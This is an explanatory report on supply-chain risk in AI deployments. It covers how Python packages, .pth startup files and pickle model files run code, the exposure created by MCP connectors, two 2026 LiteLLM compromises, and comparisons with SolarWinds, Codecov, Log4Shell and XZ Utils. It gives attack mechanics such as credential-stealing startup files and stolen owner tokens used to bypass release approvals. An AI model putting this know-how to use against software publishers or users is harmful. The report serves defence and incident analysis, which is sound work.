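# Third-party components in AI deployments: how insecure integration creates exposure and how to limit it

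## What third-party components do in an AI system and why they are installed without review

A third-party component is software, or a service running on someone else's computers, that an organisation uses but did not write. Almost every working AI system contains many of them. A company that wants a language model to answer its customers' mail will typically rent the model, take the code that calls it from a public library, and connect it to the mailbox with another developer's program. Its own engineers write the rest. This saves months of work, but outsiders wrote much of the code with access to the mailbox, so a mistake or a break-in at any of those suppliers can affect the company. A supply chain attack is one that targets a supplier in order to reach the people who use its product.

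### The parts of a typical deployment

In the customer-mail assistant, the model library turns a function call in the company's program into a request to the model provider and attaches a credential (a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system). Companies that buy from several providers often add a gateway, which all requests pass through and which holds the keys for every provider. An orchestration framework runs the steps in order: fetching the customer's past orders, building the prompt, sending it and checking the answer. Connectors give the system access to outside tools, accounts and data, in this case the mailbox and the order database.

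Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for how AI applications find and call outside tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and despite the name it often runs on the user's laptop. Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, also accept skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that the agent reads directly. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found skills in nine and MCP in eight.

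People tend to forget two other kinds of component, model files and hosted services, because adding them doesn't feel like installing software. A company that runs a model on its own machines downloads the model file, usually from a public hub such as Hugging Face. A hosted service may need no installation. For example, once an employee presses "allow" on a consent screen, an outside company's note-taking tool can read the employee's calendar.

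A model that only produces text can misinform its reader. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that when the same model is connected to files, email, databases and cloud services, a bad output can have effects outside the conversation. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) quotes a participant at an industry meeting in March 2025 who contrasted this access with how carefully companies control entry to their buildings: "You can't get in without a badge, but the LLM gets access to everything."

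Connectors also differ from ordinary libraries in what triggers them. A programmer writes the call to a library function and so knows when it will run. With an MCP server, the model's output determines which tool runs and when. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% require a person's approval before a tool runs, while 90.8% keep some log, which helps after the tool has run. Of two chat applications in the study, NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and writes a log entry, while ChatMCP opens a dialog box that the user has to answer first.

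### How installed code gets to run

When a developer types `pip install` and a package name, pip, the standard installer for Python, looks the package up in a registry, a public index of components (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). It picks a release, reads the list of other packages that release needs, and repeats the search for each of those. These additional packages are called transitive dependencies, and the team that installs them didn't choose them and often couldn't name them. According to the pip documentation, pip installs dependencies before the packages that need them. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) makes the general point that picking a package means accepting its whole chain of dependencies.

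Installing a package with pip can run code as well as copy files. The pip documentation's *Secure installs* page says that pip does not check for remote tampering by default and that installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* groups the opportunities for code to run by when they occur.

Code can run during installation. If a package comes as source code, pip has to build it by running a program supplied by the package's author. That program can read the private keys of the developer installing it before the package is ever used. Pre-built packages, called wheels in Python, skip the build step. But according to the handbook, Christopher Ariza reported at the PyTexas conference in 2026 that 454 of the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI still ship an older style of build script.

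Code also runs at import, when a program loads the package to use it. Python runs the package's opening file from top to bottom before the import finishes. Legitimate packages use this file for routine setup, so malicious code placed there is hard to distinguish from it. In April 2026, two malicious releases of Lightning, a library for training models, started a background task at import while the program continued normally.

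The least familiar opportunity for a package to run code comes each time Python starts. The folder that holds installed packages may contain small text files whose names end in `.pth`. These files normally list more folders to search, but Python executes any line in them that begins with "import". It does this at every start, even if the program doesn't use the package, according to a note from Python's *bpo-33944* (2019). A malicious release of LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling language models, used this method in March 2026. Packages can get the same effect with a file named `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also looks for and loads at every start.

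Python's developers have begun to close the `.pth` route. Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, proposed replacing the executable lines with a separate file that names the function to call, so that an auditor can at least see which packages run code at startup. According to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15*, that version, released on 9 October 2026, supports the new files. The old lines will keep working until version 3.18, when Python will start ignoring them, according to the Python documentation. The change makes startup code more visible, but in its *PEP 829* acceptance notice, the Python Steering Council asked Warsaw to state plainly that the wider threat of a malicious package running code at startup is unchanged.

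Model files are third-party components too, although most people think of them as data. Several popular formats rely on pickle, Python's method for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run any code its author put there. Newer formats look safer because they describe the model in plain data. But *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown vulnerabilities in tools that advertise secure loading, each of which let a crafted model file run whatever code an attacker chose. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" in a private exchange about one of the vulnerabilities.

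Once any of this code is running, nothing inside the program restricts it. An operating system grants permissions to a process (one running program), and Python loads every library into the process that imports it, so the library shares the same memory and permissions as the company's own code. A package for reading PDF files can open a network connection, copy the provider keys from the program's settings, or replace a function in another library with its own version. Python's audit hooks report actions that are otherwise hard to observe, but they can't contain malicious code, which can "trivially disable or bypass" them, according to the documentation change in Python's *gh-87604* (2022).

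The usual safeguard is to restrict the whole process from outside. *Threadbox* (2025), which proposes a finer-grained method, describes the problem this causes for a web application with many functions. Developers must either give the process every permission that any function needs or split the program into separate processes.

A local MCP server already runs as a separate process, but that separation protects the user less than it might seem to. *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains that the server runs under the user's identity and inherits the user's files and environment settings, so it can read much of what the user can read. A remote MCP server doesn't have this access to the user's computer, but anyone on the internet can call it unless its author added access controls. By May 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints. That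 count includes servers that require a login, so it doesn't show how many can be used without one.

A component's *blast radius* is everything an attacker can read, change or spend after taking control of it. For the PDF reader inside the mail assistant, that includes the mailbox, the order database and the budget for model calls, because the program it runs in can reach all of them. For a gateway, it includes the keys to every provider. Blast radius doesn't depend on the size or quality of the component's code, so a forty-line helper has the same blast radius as a large framework running in the same process.

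### Malicious, vulnerable, or badly connected

The term "insecure component" covers three different situations. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) read 753 posts in which developers of AI projects discussed security problems, and their examples include all three situations.

A component can contain hostile code that somebody put there on purpose. For example, a user of sd-scripts, a set of tools for training image models, reported that antivirus software had found a trojan in a dependency. A component can also contain an unintentional vulnerability. llama-cpp-python, which runs language models on a local machine, relied on an old library that left it open to an injection attack. Even when a component is sound, its user can connect it unsafely. People exposed more than 1,000 copies of the image-generation program ComfyUI to the public internet by starting it with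 an option that accepts connections from any address.

The difference matters because a fix for one problem can be useless or harmful for another. An update repairs a vulnerability but does not secure an exposed ComfyUI instance, and if an attacker has taken over the project, the update delivers the hostile code. One failure can also make another worse. In keras-tuner, a tool for adjusting model settings, a developer objected that the build pipeline (the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software) used a token with permission to write everything. This configuration fault is harmless by itself, but an attacker who compromised any dependency in the pipeline could have used the token to publish malicious releases to all of the project's users.

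Problems with dependencies came up in 24% of these posts and problems with deployment in about 22%. The most frequent dependency complaint was an outdated package with a known vulnerability. The posts can't reliably show how common each situation is, because developers write about what they notice. They get automatic warnings about outdated packages but don't post about malicious ones that go undetected.

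### Why installation comes before review

There is little evidence on how teams choose AI components. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 have small samples and cover either software in general or only one kind of component.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day of discussion among ten practitioners from eight organisations in September 2025. It describes component selection in most organisations as a "loose, developer-driven process". Developers pick what they need, and teams rely on automatic scanners, mainly GitHub's Dependabot, to flag problems once the component is in use. Security staff step in when a scanner flags a problem. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but because they spent a day discussing supply chain security, they probably work at organisations that take it more seriously than most. Selection is therefore unlikely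 to be stricter elsewhere.

The developer who picks the package is not responsible for security, and the people who are responsible were not involved in the decision. MCP servers are even harder to track than packages. With a package manager, a team must declare its libraries in a standard file that a scanner can read. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of MCP applications list their servers in a file, but most of them use different names for it.

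Lack of time is another reason components go unreviewed. Installing a package takes one line and a few seconds, whereas reading its code and that of all its dependencies could take weeks. A local MCP server can take even less effort, since one line in a settings file may be enough to download the program and start it on demand. A review also covers only the version that somebody read, so it soon goes out of date if the project publishes every few days. Defaults discourage review too, because developers often choose them so that a first demonstration works at once, and a working demonstration tends to stay in service. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) reports that 77% of 75 JavaScript package developers called security important or extremely important. Yet 49 of the 75 named lack of time as an obstacle to it, and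 14 never update their dependencies or audit them for vulnerabilities. Anyone who installs these developers' packages also installs the unaudited dependencies.

Instead of reviewing a component themselves, teams often look for signs that someone else has. *Beyond Stars* (2026) reports that developers compare packages by GitHub stars, download counts and recent activity. They assume that if a popular package had a problem, one of its many users would have noticed. But those users may all be making the same assumption, and *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that stars are a weak guide to the security of MCP servers.

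Reassuring labels have a similar effect. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people who had shared or loaded models two snippets of code that differed only in a setting named `safe_mode`. When the setting was off, 44 of them worried that the model might run arbitrary code, compared with 8 when it was on. Yet the researchers had found ways to run code with the setting on. Thirty-nine of the 53 also said that using a hub that scans uploads would make them more comfortable. But when the researchers uploaded their own exploits to Hugging Face, with permission, two were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that file format. The sample is small and the researchers call it indicative, but the drop from 44 to 8 is too large to put down to chance.

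Coding agents increasingly add packages while doing other work, without a person making the choice. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* cites earlier research in which such choices were especially error-prone. Participants at the September 2025 summit said that many of their junior engineers rely on AI-assisted coding without a basic understanding of networks or build systems, and that several organisations have teams that prioritise shipping quickly over understanding the code they ship.

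## How one widely used AI library was compromised twice in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python project that can be used as a library or a gateway. The library lets a program call more than a hundred language models through a common format. The gateway runs as a server, tracks what each team spends and stores the provider keys in its database. The cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data (*Three’s a Crowd*, 2026).

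Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March and 21 October 2026. In March they stole a publishing token and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. In October they took over LiteLLM's release pipeline, which the maintainers had rebuilt after March, and used it to build and sign the malicious version like any other release.

### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software vulnerabilities. A criminal group called TeamPCP had put malicious code into Trivy, whose developers had not finished replacing credentials after an earlier break-in. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. According to one responder's account, HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy and so fetched the hijacked one. The malicious code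 found LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token on the machine where the scan ran and sent it to the attackers.

The maintainers were cautious about this explanation at first. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the believed origin but also mentions that someone may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which the registry's security staff wrote after working with the maintainers, states that the token leaked through Trivy. It traces malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package, to the same cause. A vulnerability scanner doesn't need permission to publish packages, so the Trivy compromise exposed LiteLLM's releases only because the scanner and the token were in the same pipeline.

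The attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI. They didn't change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so installing from there was safe, and anyone who read the code there would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs to run) was also safe, because its build used a fixed list of dependency versions that didn't include the malicious ones.

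The two versions differed in what triggered the malware. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid it in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Someone who installed 1.82.7 but used only the library may never have run the malware. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a `.pth` startup file, so starting any Python program in the same installation triggered the malware.

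The malware searched for credentials and sent them, encrypted, to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) lists its targets, which included keys for logging in to other machines, saved logins for cloud services and code hosting, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It also copied command histories, where developers sometimes leave passwords by accident. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, it could spread from one machine to others, according to an analysis by the security firm SafeDep summarised in CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*.

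A bug in the malware exposed the attack. The startup file in 1.82.8 also ran in every Python process that the malware launched. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) reports that the malware therefore started new processes in an endless loop until the machine crashed, which led engineers to investigate. PyPI received the first of 13 reports 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined LiteLLM 1 hour 12 minutes later, which stopped anyone from installing it.

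### Conflicting figures for March

Published accounts disagree about how long the March versions were available and how many times they were downloaded. PyPI says they were available for 2 hours 32 minutes and downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM says they were available for "about 40 minutes", starting at 10:39 UTC. A timeline in CryptoSlate shows 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and that duration fits the HackerNoon account's estimate that the quarantine began at around 11:25. The security company Sonatype, which CryptoSlate also quotes, says the versions were available for at least two hours.

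PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because PyPI ran the servers and imposed the quarantine. However, it published durations without clock times, so the missing time could fall at the start or the end of the period. If the quarantine began at 11:25, the upload must have happened at about 08:53, well before the time LiteLLM gives. If the upload happened at 10:39, the quarantine didn't begin until about 13:11. LiteLLM's scripts for finding affected builds search from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC, which suggests an early start, but its written advice covers installations from 10:39 to 16:00. An organisation checking its records should therefore search from 08:00 to 16:00.

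The download counts are easier to reconcile. PyPI's figures work out to about 780 downloads a minute and the outside count to about 1,020. These rates are close enough that the outside count's shorter window can explain its smaller total, so it probably covers only part of the attack.

Neither number is a count of victims. An automated build may download the same package dozens of times a day, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version each time. But a single download can put malware into a container image that a company then runs on many machines. Some victims had never heard of LiteLLM, because they got it as a transitive dependency of an agent framework or an MCP server. According to CryptoSlate's timeline, 2,337 packages on PyPI depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the compromised versions.

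### October: a signed release from the official pipeline

The October attack started with a mistake in May, according to the maintainers' final account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). On 27 May someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to the company's installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and recognised that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting the file did not make the key safe, because someone could already have copied it and old versions of files on GitHub often remain reachable.

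Agents on the platform wrote code changes for LiteLLM's repositories and needed a GitHub token to propose them. The token they used belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers. A separate account that could only propose changes to certain repositories would have been enough. The token came from GitHub's command-line tool, which obtains it after the user passes the second login step. GitHub therefore did not ask whoever held the token to pass that step again, even for sensitive changes to the organisation.

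On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. The attacker then added code to internal repositories that made the build pipeline expose its stored secrets. These included tokens for two engineers with maintainer privileges and for several internal systems, where the attacker mainly looked for keys to model providers.

LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository with strict rules about who could approve changes. The attacker proposed a change that would make the pipeline take its package from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the required approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change.

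After an authorised engineer started a release, it normally still needed approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release of version 1.107.0 and another to approve it.

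*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) gives the periods when PyPI and the container registries offered the malicious version. The table combines these with Jensen and Wang's account of the response and Wiz's finding about the first use of stolen credentials.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | PyPI starts offering version 1.107.0 |
| 11:46 | Container registries start offering images with the same malware |
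| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images, after waking staff who had access |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials |

The container images were available for 50 minutes longer than the package. They also reached people who hadn't asked for version 1.107.0, because LiteLLM's pipeline attached the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` to the malicious image. A publisher can move such a label from one image to the next, so a server set to run `main-stable` could download the malware the next time it fetched the image.

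The malware again ran every time Python started. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a `.pth` file that stole credentials and a `sitecustomize.py` file that gave the attacker a way back in. In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's researchers likewise describe malware that used startup files, stole credentials and loaded more code from outside. Deleting or updating LiteLLM was therefore not enough to make a machine safe, because the attacker might already have taken the credentials or installed something else.

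This version collected much of what the March malware had taken and added some targets suited to AI systems. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), it took tokens from AI coding tools, passwords saved in browsers and the model-provider keys in the gateway's database. On a cloud machine, it also requested the temporary credentials the cloud provider issues to that machine. If the machine had permission to read an organisation's cloud storage, the attackers could use these credentials to read it too, even if the organisation kept no passwords in files.

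*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is about 470 a minute over the 104 minutes on PyPI, compared with about 780 a minute in March by PyPI's figures. Wiz and PyPI may count downloads differently, and LiteLLM's normal traffic may have changed, so the lower rate doesn't show that users had become more careful.

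Within about four and a half hours of the October upload, someone was testing Amazon cloud credentials stolen by the malware to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz connects this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that the fastest such testing Wiz saw in March came about 24 hours after the theft. These are single observations by one company and may not be typical. Still, a team in Europe that heard about the October attack the next morning was too late to replace the credentials before someone tested them.

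News reports from the first two days give a different account of how the attacker got in. At the time, LiteLLM believed the attacker had found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet, probably after exploiting a recently patched vulnerability. Markovic and the South Korean PyTorch forum's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) both repeat a version of this account. Jensen and Wang replaced it on 23 October and warned that some earlier updates had been inaccurate or incomplete.

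### Victims, arrests and attribution

The best evidence about victims of the March attack comes from a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data that the security company Hudson Rock analysed in August. Markovic reports that Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A second company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed close to 2,500 organisations. The attack may also have affected hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

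These numbers describe exposure and don't show how many of the companies the attackers went on to enter. A company's domain can appear in the archive because one contractor's laptop held a login for it, even if that login was worthless or out of date. The archive does show that the March malware sent back a great deal of real data in a few hours, which the download counts alone couldn't establish.

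Less is known about the October compromise. LiteLLM is a confirmed victim, since the attacker took tokens from its internal systems. Wiz's observation means that at least some users lost working credentials or nearly did. But by 26 October, according to Martin, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by version 1.107.0. This is at most weak evidence that few breaches happened, because the release was only five days old and companies often take longer than that to find out what an intruder did.

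Wiz attributed the March attack to TeamPCP. On 26 August, Australian police arrested two alleged members of the group, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia, as Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports. The men face 14 charges between them, according to Vicens (2026) in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*. The younger man's charges include supplying data for use in computer offences and dealing with the proceeds of crime. An FBI official quoted in iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* (2026) said the group's code had potentially compromised more than a thousand organisations. That figure covers more than the LiteLLM attack but is lower than Hudson Rock's count for LiteLLM alone, probably because the FBI and Hudson Rock defined "compromised"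 differently.

Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker. The two attacks share several features, including the startup files and the imitation LiteLLM addresses. This is weak evidence of a common author, because security companies had published detailed analyses of the March malware and anyone could have copied its methods. The arrests eight weeks before the October release don't rule out TeamPCP, since other members may still be free.

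### Why the repairs after March did not stop October

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases, replaced the maintainers' credentials and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. Staff compared earlier releases with the source code to confirm that they were clean. On 30 March they published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline with isolated build environments and extra checks. They began signing container images so that users could verify where an image came from. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI gives a project's pipeline a short-lived token for each release. The pipeline therefore no longer has to store a permanent token that a hijacked scanner could steal.

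These measures closed the route used in March and forced the October attacker to work through LiteLLM's pipeline. The approval rules on the release repository then blocked the first attempt. But the new safeguards protected the pipeline only from outsiders, and the owner of the GitHub organisation could still switch them off. Once the attacker had the owner's token, the isolated environments, signatures and short-lived publishing tokens all worked as designed and helped deliver malware. A signature shows which pipeline produced a file, but not whether the people controlling that pipeline were authorised to do so.

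In their first report on the October attack, LiteLLM's maintainers wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The final account makes them look much less independent. The owner's token gave access to the engineers' tokens and could override the repository's restrictions. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could also have removed the release approval rule. They think the attacker used the two engineers' tokens to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the logs.

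For this reason, the relaxed release rule probably mattered less than it seems. Keeping the office device in the process would have forced the attacker to disable one more setting, which might have alerted someone. But the attacker had already taken the conspicuous step of disabling the release repository's restrictions, and LiteLLM did not notice the attack until the malicious version was public. Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack at its first step. Giving the agents a token with narrow permissions would have limited the damage even with the key exposed. Much of LiteLLM's hardening after March had instead focused on the release pipeline.

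Switching from the PyPI package to the official container image after the March attack would not by itself have protected a team in October. The image was safe in March, when the PyPI package was compromised, but in October the compromised pipeline produced both, and both carried the malware. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise release escaped the October attack. Staying on an older version while the malicious one was available protected users in both attacks.

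In *What we are changing after October 21*, published on 30 October, LiteLLM's maintainers discussed the failure of their earlier work. They had already begun to address the attack's causes. During the response, they removed every member from the GitHub organisation except one trusted account and started revoking every token for every internal system, including those the attacker had probably never reached. This was disruptive, but it avoided repeating the mistake made in May, when staff identified a key for revocation but left it active.

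On 2 November LiteLLM announced a different release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which receives fixes for an extended period. A slower schedule could reduce the pressure that led staff to relax the approval rule in October. Since 15 November LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, so an intruder can no longer steal that key and sign files elsewhere. However, an intruder who controls the pipeline could still produce a valid signature, as happened in October.

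LiteLLM has also opened a private registry, where customers can get fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public does. In November LiteLLM announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had finished reviewing its code and that the resulting fixes would follow over the next three to four weeks. Both measures address vulnerabilities in LiteLLM's own code, but according to the maintainers' final account, neither attack depended on such a vulnerability.

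## How AI component incidents compare with SolarWinds, Log4Shell, Codecov and XZ Utils

The LiteLLM attackers used methods that security teams already knew from ordinary software. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), who work on threat intelligence at Google, write that a few landmark cases, including the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, shaped the industry's idea of a supply chain attack for years. Codecov (2021) and XZ Utils (2024) are later examples. Log4Shell (2021) was an accidental flaw in a library, but it showed how widely one component can spread untracked. None of the four incidents involved an AI component, so they give a baseline for judging what AI adds.

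### SolarWinds: a backdoor in a signed update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks and managing their devices. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, dates the break-in at the company to as early as January 2019 and attributes it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds never established how the intruders got in. It thinks they most likely exploited an unknown flaw in another supplier's product, guessed a password or tricked an employee.

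The intruders added a backdoor to Orion without changing its source code. They placed a tool on the build system, which turns source code into a finished program, and the tool inserted the backdoor during that step. They tested the method in October 2019, then used it on updates released between March and June 2020. SolarWinds signed the infected updates without knowing what they contained. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public analysis, shows SolarWinds' digital signature, dated 24 March 2020, on the infected file.

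The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, then contacted its operators through web traffic that imitated Orion's own. The operators chose which victims to pursue. Investigators first found evidence of the campaign in November 2020, about eight months after SolarWinds signed the compromised update.

Nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, but SolarWinds estimates the intruders hacked fewer than 100. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it. Others ran Orion on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't reach its operators. The company has an interest in a low number and based its estimate on a sample of network records, but it says its figure is consistent with US government estimates. A US official counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

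### Codecov: an altered script in the build pipeline

Codecov measures how much of a program is covered by its tests. Customers' build pipelines downloaded a small script from Codecov, the Bash Uploader, and ran it to send in their results. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that an attacker found a storage key left in an intermediate layer of one of the company's public container images. Anyone could download and inspect that layer.

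With that key the attacker could change the script in Codecov's storage. The changed version sent the attacker the addresses of the customer's code repositories and the pipeline's environment variables, settings that often contain credentials. According to *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the changes began on 31 January 2021, Codecov discovered them on 1 April and it notified customers on 15 April. The attacker therefore had 60 days before discovery, and customers who relied on Codecov's notice waited another two weeks before they knew to replace their credentials.

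One customer discovered the attack by computing the script's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and finding that it didn't match the one on GitHub. Customers had always been able to run this check, but Codecov admits that it hadn't documented it properly. The security firm Arete reported that Codecov had about 29,000 customers. Codecov told affected customers individually which of their variables might have leaked, but there is no public count of the credentials the attacker used.

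Codecov also said that replacing all its keys afterwards was hard. It struggled to find out when each one was created, where it was used and how to revoke it. LiteLLM's staff had a similar problem in 2026, when they meant to revoke an exposed master key but missed it.

### Log4Shell: an honest flaw several layers down

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In July 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let it look up data on other servers. According to the US government's inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), this created a flaw because Log4j carried out any lookup command in the text of a log message. An attacker could type such a command into any field that a program would log, and Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

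An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw on 24 November 2021. Details became public on 9 December, a day before the maintainers released a fix, and within five days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Researchers kept finding related flaws, so the maintainers published three more fixed versions by 28 December.

For most organisations the hardest part was finding Log4j, since nobody had a list of the products that contained it. Google (2021) first counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages, then reduced this to just over 17,000, about 4% of the main Java registry, after learning that only one of Log4j's two main parts had the flaw. *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability (Google)* (corbet, 2021) quotes Google's analysis that Log4j was more than one level down the chain of dependencies in over 80% of affected packages,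 and most often five levels down. Those figures are based on the larger, uncorrected count. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was somewhat surprised to find less exploitation of Log4j than experts had predicted. It also found that no authoritative source tracks exploitation and that many organisations don't record it, so the difference can't be quantified. Vulnerable copies stayed in use for a long time. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 40% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions soon after the fix, and Sonatype, which runs the Java registry, put the share above 10% nearly three years later.

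*Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) defines a supply chain attack as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery". Log4Shell doesn't meet this definition, because nobody tampered with the software. Signatures and secure build systems would still have delivered the flawed version, but a good inventory and a quick update helped.

### XZ Utils: a maintainer's trust won over two years

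XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of it. Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and then more useful ones. In 2022 other, probably invented, correspondents complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that health problems limited his work and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published their first release.

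The XZ Utils backdoor arrived in February 2024, hidden in binary files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source code. The backdoor targeted SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. SSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified it to work with a system component that does. On an affected machine, the attacker could run any command without logging in.

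Andres Freund, a developer who was "*not* a security researcher", discovered the XZ backdoor after noticing that logins were using too much processor time (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and alerted Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly pre-release systems, such as Debian's testing version and the Fedora 40 beta.

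### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Way in | Trust signal that failed | Time to discovery | Exposed and exploited | What a user could have limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unknown entry, then the build system | Supplier's signature | About 8 months | Nearly 18,000 customers exposed; fewer than 100 hacked | Orion's internet access |
| Codecov, 2021 | Storage key in a public container image | Official download address | 60 days | About 29,000 customers in all; no count of exploitation | Credentials in the pipeline; running an unchecked script |
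| Log4Shell, 2021 | Accidental flaw in a 2013 feature | Wide use and ordinary code review | Over 8 years | Over 17,000 packages affected; no reliable count of exploitation | Unlisted copies; outgoing connections |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Trust gained over two years | Maintainer's standing | 33 days | Mostly pre-release systems; no count of exploitation | Use of pre-release versions; who could reach SSH |
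| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing token stolen through a scanner | Project's name on PyPI | 79 minutes | Over 119,000 downloads; stolen data linked to 2,488 corporate domains | Automatic updates; credentials on the machine |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Master key that nobody revoked | Official pipeline and signature | About 80 minutes | About 49,000 downloads; no confirmed breach by 26 October | Automatic updates; the machine's cloud permissions |

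The exposure figures use different units (customers, packages and downloads), so they can't be used to rank the incidents by size. Times are measured from the first malicious release or change for the five attacks, and from when Log4j's maintainers accepted the vulnerable feature for Log4Shell.

In all five attacks, users received something different from the source code a reviewer would have read. A Codecov customer caught the difference by comparing hashes. That comparison is less conclusive for a project like XZ, whose release archives legitimately contained generated files that were missing from the source code, so one more didn't look suspicious. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection. Log4j's flaw, by contrast, was in public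 source code for more than eight years, which is a reason not to expect too much from public inspection of source code.

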